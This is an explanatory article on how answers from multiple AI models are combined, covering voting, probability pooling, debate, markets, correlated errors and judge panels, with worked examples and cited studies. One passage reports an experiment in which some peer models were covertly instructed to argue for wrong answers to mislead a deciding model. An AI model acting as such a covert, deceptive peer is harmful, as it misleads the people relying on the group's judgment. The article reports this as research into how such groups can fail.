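# Belief aggregation and influence aggregation when many AI models judge together

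## What separates pooling beliefs from pooling influence?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly work in groups. Several models answer the same question, and some procedure combines their answers into one. Developers hope that, as in a jury or committee, members who know different things and make different mistakes will do better together than most of them would alone. Unlike jurors, though, models are easy to copy, and each copy adds a vote without adding any knowledge.

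*Belief aggregation* combines judgments according to the evidence behind them, counting shared evidence once. *Influence aggregation* combines them according to how many copies a model has, how often it repeats itself, how long it persists or what resources it has, regardless of the evidence. Most real procedures do some of both, and the same procedure may mostly pool evidence in one group and mostly pool influence in another.

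### Five ways to combine answers

The simplest method is a majority vote, in which each model names an answer and the most common one wins. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vote ignores how accurate each model is and how closely its answers correlate with those of the others. The eighteenth-century jury theorem gives conditions under which a vote finds the truth anyway.

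Models can also report probabilities, which are then combined. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) surveys the main methods. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Multiplicative pooling, which includes the geometric mean, multiplies them and rescales the result.

In peer debate, models read one another's answers or reasons and answer again, often for several rounds. A vote may still settle the outcome. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2023. Judged debate is older. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested that two models argue opposing sides and a separate judge decide from the transcript. Both methods are called "debate", which causes confusion because the theoretical guarantees for judged debate assume optimal play and a particular kind of judge. *TRACE* (2026) warns that these guarantees do not cover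 ordinary discussion among models.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and observers read the price as a probability. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, explains how private information gets into the price. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells. The others see it drop, infer what the seller might know, and then trade too. Experiments often use an automatic market maker with a market scoring rule, a formula that sets prices and charges traders for moving them.

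### The ideal of pooled evidence

The best answer a group could give would be based on everything its members have seen, not just on their opinions. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) calls the imaginary judge who could give this answer the "omniscient expert". This expert observes every member's private signal, knows how reliable the signals are and how they depend on one another, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) still uses this benchmark. Belief aggregation succeeds to the extent that the group's answer comes close to the expert's probability, which counts each piece of evidence once.

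The ideal forecast can be far better than any forecast derived from the members' reports. Arieli and colleagues give an example that amounts to two coin tosses. Each of two experts sees one coin, and the event happens exactly when the coins differ. Alone, each expert can only forecast 1/2, and no vote or average of the two forecasts improves on that. An omniscient expert, who sees both coins, knows the answer for certain, and so would the two experts if they told each other what they saw. This is the best argument for letting models share what they know before they vote.

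Counting each piece of evidence once is different from counting each source once, because two models that read the same long document may each notice something the other missed. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for a simple case in which one source issues three noisy reports, each right 65% of the time, and all three agree. If their errors are independent, the reports are worth three independent reports. They are worth 1.70 at an error correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6, and their worth falls to a single report only at a correlation of 1, when they are copies.

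### One model, copied twice

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1/2 of being true. Models A, B and C each receive an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. A answers "true", while B and C answer "false".

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds. The starting odds are 1 to 1. A's signal multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and the signals of B and C each multiply them by 3/7. The final odds are 3/7, which is a probability of 0.30.

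Now someone runs two more copies of A on A's signal. Both answer "true", as A did, and the vote flips to 3 to 2 for "true". A formula that treats all five answers as independent multiplies the odds by 7/3 three times and by 3/7 twice, which gives odds of 7/3, or a probability of 0.70. But the five answers are based on only three signals, which still support a probability of 0.30.

| Method | A, B and C | With two copies of A |
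|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | false, 2 to 1 | true, 3 to 2 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Bayes' rule, treating every answer as independent | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Bayes' rule, each signal once | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The copies shift the average less than they shift the results of the other methods they mislead, but the average is wrong even without them because it doesn't count independent agreement as additional evidence. The signals of B and C alone would justify a probability of 0.16, but the average of their reports is 0.30.

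The 0.70 would be correct if the two extra models had received fresh signals that happened to agree with A's, and the five answers would look exactly the same. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves a theorem to this effect using two reports instead of five. Two models that are each right 70% of the time both answer "true". If one copied the other, the correct probability is 0.70, and if they had separate evidence, it is about 0.845. No rule that uses only the reports can be right in both cases, so one also has to know where the answers came from. In the five-answer example, the two correct probabilities are further apart, and even a compromise of 0.50 is off by 0.20 in either case.

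Bara also defines an *epistemic Sybil* as a report Z that adds no information about the truth Θ to the reports R already in hand, so that I(Θ; Z | R) = 0. In computer security, a "Sybil" is one participant posing as many. Z's wording and argument can both be new, but a correct pooling rule should still give the same answer with or without Z.

### Volume, persistence and resources

The example of the copied model suggests a general test for influence, which is to hold the evidence fixed, alter something else about the group, and see whether the combined answer changes.

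Copies, repetition and length are all forms of volume. In Bara's main experiment, a small model repeatedly read the same memo about a fictional company's revenue. A formula that assumed the estimates were independent pooled them into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range did so 94% of the time with one reading but 26% of the time with 32, because it shrank much faster than the error. When Bara kept the number of reports at 16 but gave each one its own source, the range contained the true figure 93% of the time.

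The number and length of answers can also sway a model that reads them and decides for itself. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a deciding model the opinions of five peers, some of them covertly instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the deciding models coped with one or two such peers but lost accuracy steeply with three, a majority. With all five, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. Accuracy also dropped as a single misleading peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Some deference is reasonable, because agreement among five truly independent peers would be good evidence. The main models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

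An agent can also gain influence without copies, by refusing to change its mind. In the example of A, B and C, suppose A stays at 0.70 whatever it hears, while B and C start at 0.30 and adopt the group's average after each round. B and C move to 0.43, then 0.52, then 0.58, and after ten rounds they are at 0.69. The group ends up close to A's opinion, although B and C together had better evidence. This is a special case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which an agent's next belief mixes its starting belief, its current belief and its peers' beliefs. According to *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), the model describes discussions among LLMs well. In this model, the group's final belief is a weighted average of its members' starting beliefs, and stubborn members get more weight. If the model were exact, discussion could never solve the coin puzzle, because every weighted average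 of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2.

The influence of persistence is clearest when no answer is correct. In a naming game, agents try to agree on a name for something, and any name will do. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) cites experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues in which a minority of scripted agents that always used the same name could overturn a convention among LLMs. Evidence cannot explain that outcome, since no name was correct.

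Resources matter most in markets. Suppose the price is 0.30 when B and C run out of money and A has plenty left. A can buy until the price reaches 0.70, and nobody has the money to push it back. Competing traders should eventually correct such a price, but it may take a long time. Galanis cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shocked prices in 817 prediction markets used by human traders and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

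An agent's rank can increase its influence in a discussion, as a trader's money does in a market. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, Das and Roy (2026) varied the status of the agent presenting a piece of evidence while keeping the evidence the same. Models generally accepted strong, correct evidence whatever the agent's status, but they gave weak or incorrect evidence much more weight when it came from a high-status agent.

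### Older names for the same concerns

The paired terms "belief aggregation" and "influence aggregation" are working definitions, not settled vocabulary. Statisticians and philosophers use "belief aggregation" more loosely, for any method of combining several people's probabilities. Economists use "information aggregation" when a vote or a market combines scattered private knowledge.

The closest older terms for pooling influence come from a model of human opinion. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, define persuasion bias as a failure to allow for repetition in what one hears. They show that it leads to social influence, where people's sway over the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*,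 use a similar phrase for something they measured by asking 144 people, in groups of twelve, to estimate facts such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border five times each. People who could see the others' estimates drew closer together and grew more confident, but the groups' error did not fall significantly. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues in reply that whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd is at the start.

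Das and Roy draw the distinction closest to the one between belief aggregation and influence aggregation. They separate "epistemic influence", when an agent changes its mind because of useful information, from "social influence", when it does so because of who the source is. Both terms describe a change of mind, but influence aggregation can happen without one. In the table above, two copies of A reversed the vote although no model heard from any other.

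### Weight that accuracy earns

Members with more reliable signals should still count for more. Suppose A's signal is right 90% of the time, while B's and C's are still right 70% of the time. A's "true" now multiplies the odds by 9, and the two answers of "false" divide them by 49/9, so the claim has a 0.62 probability of being true. The evidence favors A's answer, but a majority vote would choose "false".

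Ai and colleagues derive the best weights for the general case. If there are two possible answers and the models' errors are independent, a model that is right with probability x should get weight ln(x/(1 − x)). A model that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85 and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, so the better model outweighs two of the weaker ones but not three.

Das and Roy tested whether it matters that influence follows ability in groups of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, discussion raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points when they concentrated influence on the more competent agents, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points when they concentrated it on the less competent ones. Influence was about equally concentrated in both arrangements, so inequality alone cannot explain the difference. The pattern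 was the same on grade-school mathematics and in a simulated household. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, giving the more competent agents more influence raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The hard part is finding out which models should get more weight. Ai and colleagues note that measuring accuracy takes many questions with known answers, which are expensive or do not exist. A majority vote avoids this problem by weighting every model equally. They prove that this is the best policy when the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

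## When does a vote find the truth?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its individual members. His jury theorem is still the standard argument for letting many models vote. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, lists its four assumptions: the group chooses between two answers by simple majority, each voter is right more than half the time, all are equally accurate, and each votes independently. Under these conditions, a group with an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

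If three voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine voters, it is right 90% of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an upper limit of exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²) on the majority's error for N voters with accuracy p, which is about 0.0003 for 100 voters at 70%. The effect reverses when voters' accuracy is below 50%. Nine voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

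These figures are averages over many votes, and the reliability of a particular result depends on its margin. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if each adviser is right with probability p, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). Fourteen advisers at 70% are right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. A 2 to 0 vote is just as reliable as an 8 to 6 vote, because under independence each pair of opposing votes cancels out.

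Ai and colleagues proved that majority voting is the best rule under these assumptions. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) adds the condition that the two answers are equally likely beforehand. When some voters are more accurate than others, a majority can do worse than its best member. For example, if one voter is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time. Differences in accuracy matter less in large groups. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews proofs that, as a group of independent voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if the voters are better than chance on average.

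### The effective number of votes

Independence is harder to do without, and models that learned from similar text are unlikely to have it. To see what correlation does, score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single vote then has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of votes has correlation r, the share of right votes among N has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

For independent votes, the variance of the average would be p(1 − p)/N. The average of N correlated votes therefore varies as much as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones, a number called the *effective number of votes*. The formula goes back to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling, where the same problem arises because neighbors tend to give similar answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which come to 2.6 effective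 votes.

| Votes cast | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

As N grows, the effective number of independent votes approaches a ceiling of 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, the ceiling is about 3.3. The first nine votes are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and the next ninety-one add only about 0.6. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same pattern in numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. A set of dependent sources was worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the upper limits on that number tended to be "remarkably low".

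The ceiling assumes that each new voter is as correlated with the others as they already are with one another. It may not hold if the group keeps adding voters who are less alike. Braha and de Aguiar cite Marcus Pivato's 2017 result that large groups can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how far agreement should move a belief. For three votes, it is therefore slightly higher than the values Shao, Rezaei and Kamali calculated for three agreeing reports.

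### Why the effective number is not an accuracy

One way to estimate how often the group will be right is to put the effective number of votes into Condorcet's theorem. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a similar method. It treats the number of right votes as normally distributed and estimates the majority's accuracy as Φ((p − 1/2)/√(p(1 − p)/N_eff)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and N_eff is the effective number of votes.

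This is an approximation, and Kaniovski shows how far off it can be. He considers three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Their effective number is 2.1 and the normal approximation gives an accuracy of 80%, but the true figure can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The table shows the two extremes for 100 questions, with independent voters for comparison.

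| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.2, worst case | 55 | 15 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Correlation 0.2, best case | 45 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Independent | 42 | 42 | 14 | 2 | 84 |

Correlations between pairs of members don't determine how often a majority of three is wrong. If individual accuracy and these correlations are held fixed, the majority is wrong least often when all three members tend to make mistakes on the same questions, because two wrong votes already decide the outcome and a third does no further harm. It is wrong most often when exactly two members tend to make mistakes together.

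Copying an opinion leader harms a large group's accuracy only if voters do it often enough. Braha and de Aguiar credit Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong (1989) with showing that a single very influential source can cap a group's accuracy however large the group becomes. Suppose that voters are right 70% of the time on their own, but each has some chance of instead copying a leader who is also right 70% of the time. If the chance of copying is 20%, a voter is still right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong (0.8 × 0.7), so a large enough crowd outvotes the leader's mistakes and is almost always right. If the chance is 40%, that figure falls to 42%, so a huge crowd repeats the leader's mistakes and is right 70% of the time.

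The effective number of votes does not correctly predict the accuracy of either crowd. The correlation between two followers is the square of the copying probability, so the effective number is at most 25 for the first crowd and 6.25 for the second. Twenty-five independent voters would still make occasional mistakes, and six would be right 84% of the time, far more often than the second crowd.

Krishna Ladha (1992) derived an upper limit on the average correlation between votes at which a majority vote still beats the group's average member. Kaniovski notes that this limit falls as the group grows. Ladha also found that negative correlation helps, since voters who make different mistakes can correct one another.

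### When all voters read the same evidence

Jurors' votes can be correlated even if no juror copies another. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, point out that jurors all hear the same case. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand jurors will be misled as easily as twelve. Their votes are independent given the evidence, but not given only whether the defendant is guilty. If ten jurors have wrongly acquitted a guilty defendant, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh will probably acquit too.

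Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that, as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. One juror is right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), the majority of nine jurors is right 74% of the time, and the majority's accuracy approaches 80% as more jurors are added. Voting reduces mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct the evidence itself, so adding models to a panel that all read the same retrieved document will not help if the document is wrong.

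A better rule than majority voting won't eliminate the error that remains when models' mistakes are correlated, either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) calculates the lowest error that any rule could reach with infinitely many equally accurate models. In its setup, each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and makes an error when the score falls below a threshold. The scores of any two models have correlation ρ. For models with accuracy α, the error never falls below Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ). At 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.3, this floor is 17%. The exact number depends on the assumed form of dependence, and because ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, one cannot substitute the correlation between observed errors.

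### One model, asked many times

Developers often ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. Each sample is drawn with fresh randomness, so the samples are independent on any given question. But the model is more likely to answer some questions correctly than others, and this alone makes its votes correlated across a set of questions.

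Suppose a test consists of questions with two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half of them and 40% on the other half. A single sample scores 65% on average, which seems to meet Condorcet's condition.

| Samples per question | Easier half | Harder half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 66% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 27% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

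A vote of three samples is slightly more accurate than a single sample, but adding more lowers accuracy because the losses on the harder half of the questions outweigh the gains on the easier half. As the number of samples grows without limit, accuracy falls to 50%, which is worse than asking once. The correlation between samples is 0.27, so the effective number of samples approaches 3.6, and the normal approximation wrongly predicts an accuracy of 73%.

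Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two main premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. For example, repeated samples are right more than half the time over the whole test, but they are independent only within each question, and on half the questions they are usually wrong. In a more extreme example from *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, the chance of a right vote varies evenly from 10% to 100%. A single voter is then right 55% of the time, and a vote of any size is right at most 56%.

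The vote converges on the model's *modal answer*, the one it gives most often. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove this for any number of possible answers. They compare the right answer with one wrong rival and score each sample +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score is δ, the gap between the two answers' probabilities. If δ is positive, the chance that the rival ties or wins after N samples is at most exp(−Nδ²/2), which shrinks toward zero as N grows. If δ is negative for some rival, the chance that the right answer wins shrinks toward zero in the same way.

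They then tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of the problems. But going from 2 copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 percentage points. On the other four tests with right-or-wrong answers, the gains were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Calculations from each model's distribution of answers predicted the vote results to within half a point on average.

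The prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, which probably made voting look worse than it often is. Two models reasoned first anyway, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting among 30 copies. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), small models also reasoned before answering, and voting over repeated samples raised their accuracy on GSM8K from 74.2% to 80.8%. On much harder problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, voting raised it only from 11.65% to 12.45%. This would happen if the right answer was usually the most common one on GSM8K but rarely was on the competition problems.

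Stronger models run into the same limit on harder questions. Nitarach used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a contest with 50 olympiad-level problems, taking a weighted vote over eight attempts at each problem. This method solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs. The contest's hosts found that, given twenty attempts, the model produces the right answer at least once on about 45.5 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap to right answers losing the vote, but some of it may be due to the twelve extra attempts.

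Averaging numerical answers has a similar limit. If a model's estimates for a question center on a value that is off by b and scatter around it with variance σ², the average of N estimates has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/N. More samples shrink only the second term. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The bias term b² accounted for about 87% of the squared error, measured in orders of magnitude, so more sampling could remove at most about 13%. Many of the reference answers were implausible, but without those questions, bias still accounted for 82% of the squared error.

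### Winning with less than half the votes

When a question has many possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers, at 10% each. With three samples and random tie-breaking, the vote is right 47% of the time, and with enough samples it is almost always right. If the question had only two answers and the model were still right 40% of the time, a three-sample vote would be right only 35% of the time.

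Voting often works well on open-ended math problems, because errors can lead to many different answers while correct derivations all lead to the same one. This advantage disappears if many samples make the same mistake. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time but a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that their models often concentrated on a single wrong answer.

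Making a model's output more random does not reliably improve a vote. It can lower the correlation between samples, but this helps only if it changes which answer gets the most votes. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation fell, and sets of 30 samples more often included at least one right answer. The accuracy of the vote stayed the same because the additional variety went into wrong answers.

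### Linear and logarithmic averages

Averaging the members' probabilities, known as linear pooling, uses the confidence that a vote discards. The main alternative is the geometric form of multiplicative pooling, also called logarithmic pooling. For a yes-or-no question, it averages the members' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability.

The linear and logarithmic averages hardly differ when forecasts are moderate. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, they agree to two decimal places with and without the copies of A, so neither protects against copies. They differ more when one member is nearly certain. For forecasts of 0.99 and 0.50, the linear average is 0.75 and the logarithmic average is 0.91. The logarithmic average's stronger response to confidence is useful if the confident member has good evidence, but dangerous if it is overconfident. A single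 forecast of 0 makes the logarithmic average 0, whatever the other forecasts are, as long as none of them is 1.

Linear and logarithmic averaging also handle new public evidence differently. Suppose two members report 0.90 and 0.50, and then everyone sees a signal that favors the claim and is right 70% of the time. The linear average of the reports is 0.70, and updating it by Bayes' rule gives 0.845. If the members update first and then average, the result is 0.83. The logarithmic average is 0.875 in either order. When the weights add up to 1, logarithmic pooling counts a new shared signal exactly once.

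It may still combine shared and private evidence incorrectly. Suppose N members all see the same signal, each also sees a private one, and the signals' errors are independent. If the claim starts at even odds, Bayes' rule adds the signals' log-odds, so each member reports the log-odds of the shared signal plus those of its private signal. The table shows how many times each method of combining the reports counts each signal.

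| Method | Shared signal | Each private signal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, each signal once | 1 | 1 |
| Adding the members' log-odds | N | 1 |
| Averaging the members' log-odds | 1 | 1/N |

Adding the log-odds treats the reports as independent, so it counts the shared signal N times. Averaging them counts the shared signal once but gives each private signal only 1/N of its proper weight. In both cases the shared signal gets N times too much weight relative to the private ones.

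With five members, the error can hide nearly everything the group knows. Suppose every signal is right 70% of the time, the shared signal points to "false", and all five private signals point to "true". Each member has one signal for the claim and one against it, and so reports 0.50. Linear pooling, logarithmic pooling and adding the log-odds all give 0.50 as well. But the group as a whole has five signals for the claim and one against it, so the correct probability is 0.97.

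Someone who knows what the members share can easily correct for it by adding up their log-odds and subtracting the shared signal's log-odds N − 1 times. As with the copied model, what they share cannot be identified from the reports alone, because five members who had seen nothing would also report 0.50. Methods that allow for overlap therefore need an account of how the sources depend on one another. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) is an early example. Its formula for combining forecasts explicitly includes the dependence between the experts or models.

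## How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

Correcting for overlap between models requires measuring it, which researchers do in two main ways. Error correlation scores each answer only as right or wrong and measures whether two models fail on the same questions. The other measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The two measures can differ because models that fail on the same questions may give different wrong answers, which harms a vote less than agreeing on one.

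### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly using data from two public leaderboards. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, or its successor. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% at random.

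Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. The strangest case was a pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Being from the same company raised a pair's agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. The best available models may therefore agree more on their errors than mediocre ones do. This may be partly because the few questions strong models still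 miss tend to have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Random choice is a low baseline because wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even people who had never met would often pick the same one. The 60% figure shows that models' wrong answers coincide, but not that the models have a common flaw.

When one model grades another, it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also simulated a labor market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

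### Nine judges, about two votes

Developers often grade AI output with a panel of models from different companies, in the hope that their errors will cancel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested such a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each judge read two statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer.

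The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of statement pairs and on two other tasks, choosing the likelier of two explanations and choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted for independent judges |
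|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Implication, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better reply | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only once, by 0.2 points. The comparison slightly favors the best judge, because Kohli picked it using the same answers that determined its score. This advantage is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points over 1,000 items. However, a developer without an answer key would not know which judge to pick.

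Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. In the main task, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were still much more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. If each judge had chosen between the two wrong labels by tossing a coin, they would all have matched on less than 1% of such items. The judges shared a bias toward "contradiction". About half of their wrong answers on the 51 items were "contradiction", although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

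Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

The majority of human annotators can be wrong, and on contested items the judges may share a defensible minority reading. Kohli therefore looked separately at the 179 items on which at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and found that the effective number of votes was still only 2.7.

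### Errors on good cases and bad ones

A judge that screens work can approve something bad or reject something good, and a single correlation combines both kinds of mistake. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the two kinds separately with 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai knew the right verdict in every case. For example, they had planted an arithmetic error in the bad math solutions and checked that each bad program failed an official test.

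Like Turkmen and colleagues, Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a hidden, normally distributed score, and they estimate the correlation between scores. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, this correlation averaged 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. Kohli's 0.39 is on a different scale because it measures the correlation between observed errors. If two judges are each right 80% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 produces an observed error correlation of about 0.37, so the two studies agree closely despite using different models and tasks. With a hidden correlation of 0.6, a majority vote of even an unlimited number of such judges would be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge.

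Li and Hai also tested eight large models from eight providers. The models' hidden correlation on bad cases was 0.90 in fact checking and 0.78 on common misconceptions. When the models reasoned first, it was 0.84 and 0.76, but these drops could be due to chance. Among smaller open-weight models, the correlation in fact checking fell by 0.19 when they reasoned first. Reasoning first may therefore help some panels, although it did not help Kohli's.

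Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous approval when judges' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Suppose nine judges screen equal numbers of good and bad proposals. Each judge independently approves a good proposal with probability 75%. One bad proposal in ten fools all nine judges, and each judge independently approves any other bad proposal with probability 1/6. All nine then approve 7.5% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones, so a proposal with nine approvals is probably bad. A proposal with exactly eight approvals is almost certainly good, because 23% of good proposals get exactly eight, compared with only about four in a million bad ones.

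The numbers in this example are extreme. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlations for good and bad cases were nearly equal, and the differences appeared in particular pairs of models and particular tasks. A developer would have to measure these differences for their own panel.

Correlations measured on one set of items can predict how committees perform on new items of the same kind. Li and Hai estimated the correlations on half of their items and used them to predict the losses of committees of three to nine agents on the other half, for every possible approval threshold and several relative weightings of the two kinds of mistake. The predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence.

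### Questions that every model gets wrong

Many methods of combining models pick one model's answer. Voting does this, and so does routing, which sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. When every model gets a question wrong, such a method does too. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Its gain over the best single model cannot exceed that model's error rate minus β.

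The ceiling does not apply to groups that can produce an answer none of their members gave. The two experts in the coin puzzle could do this by talking to each other.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is the ceiling for any method that chooses among the models' answers. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

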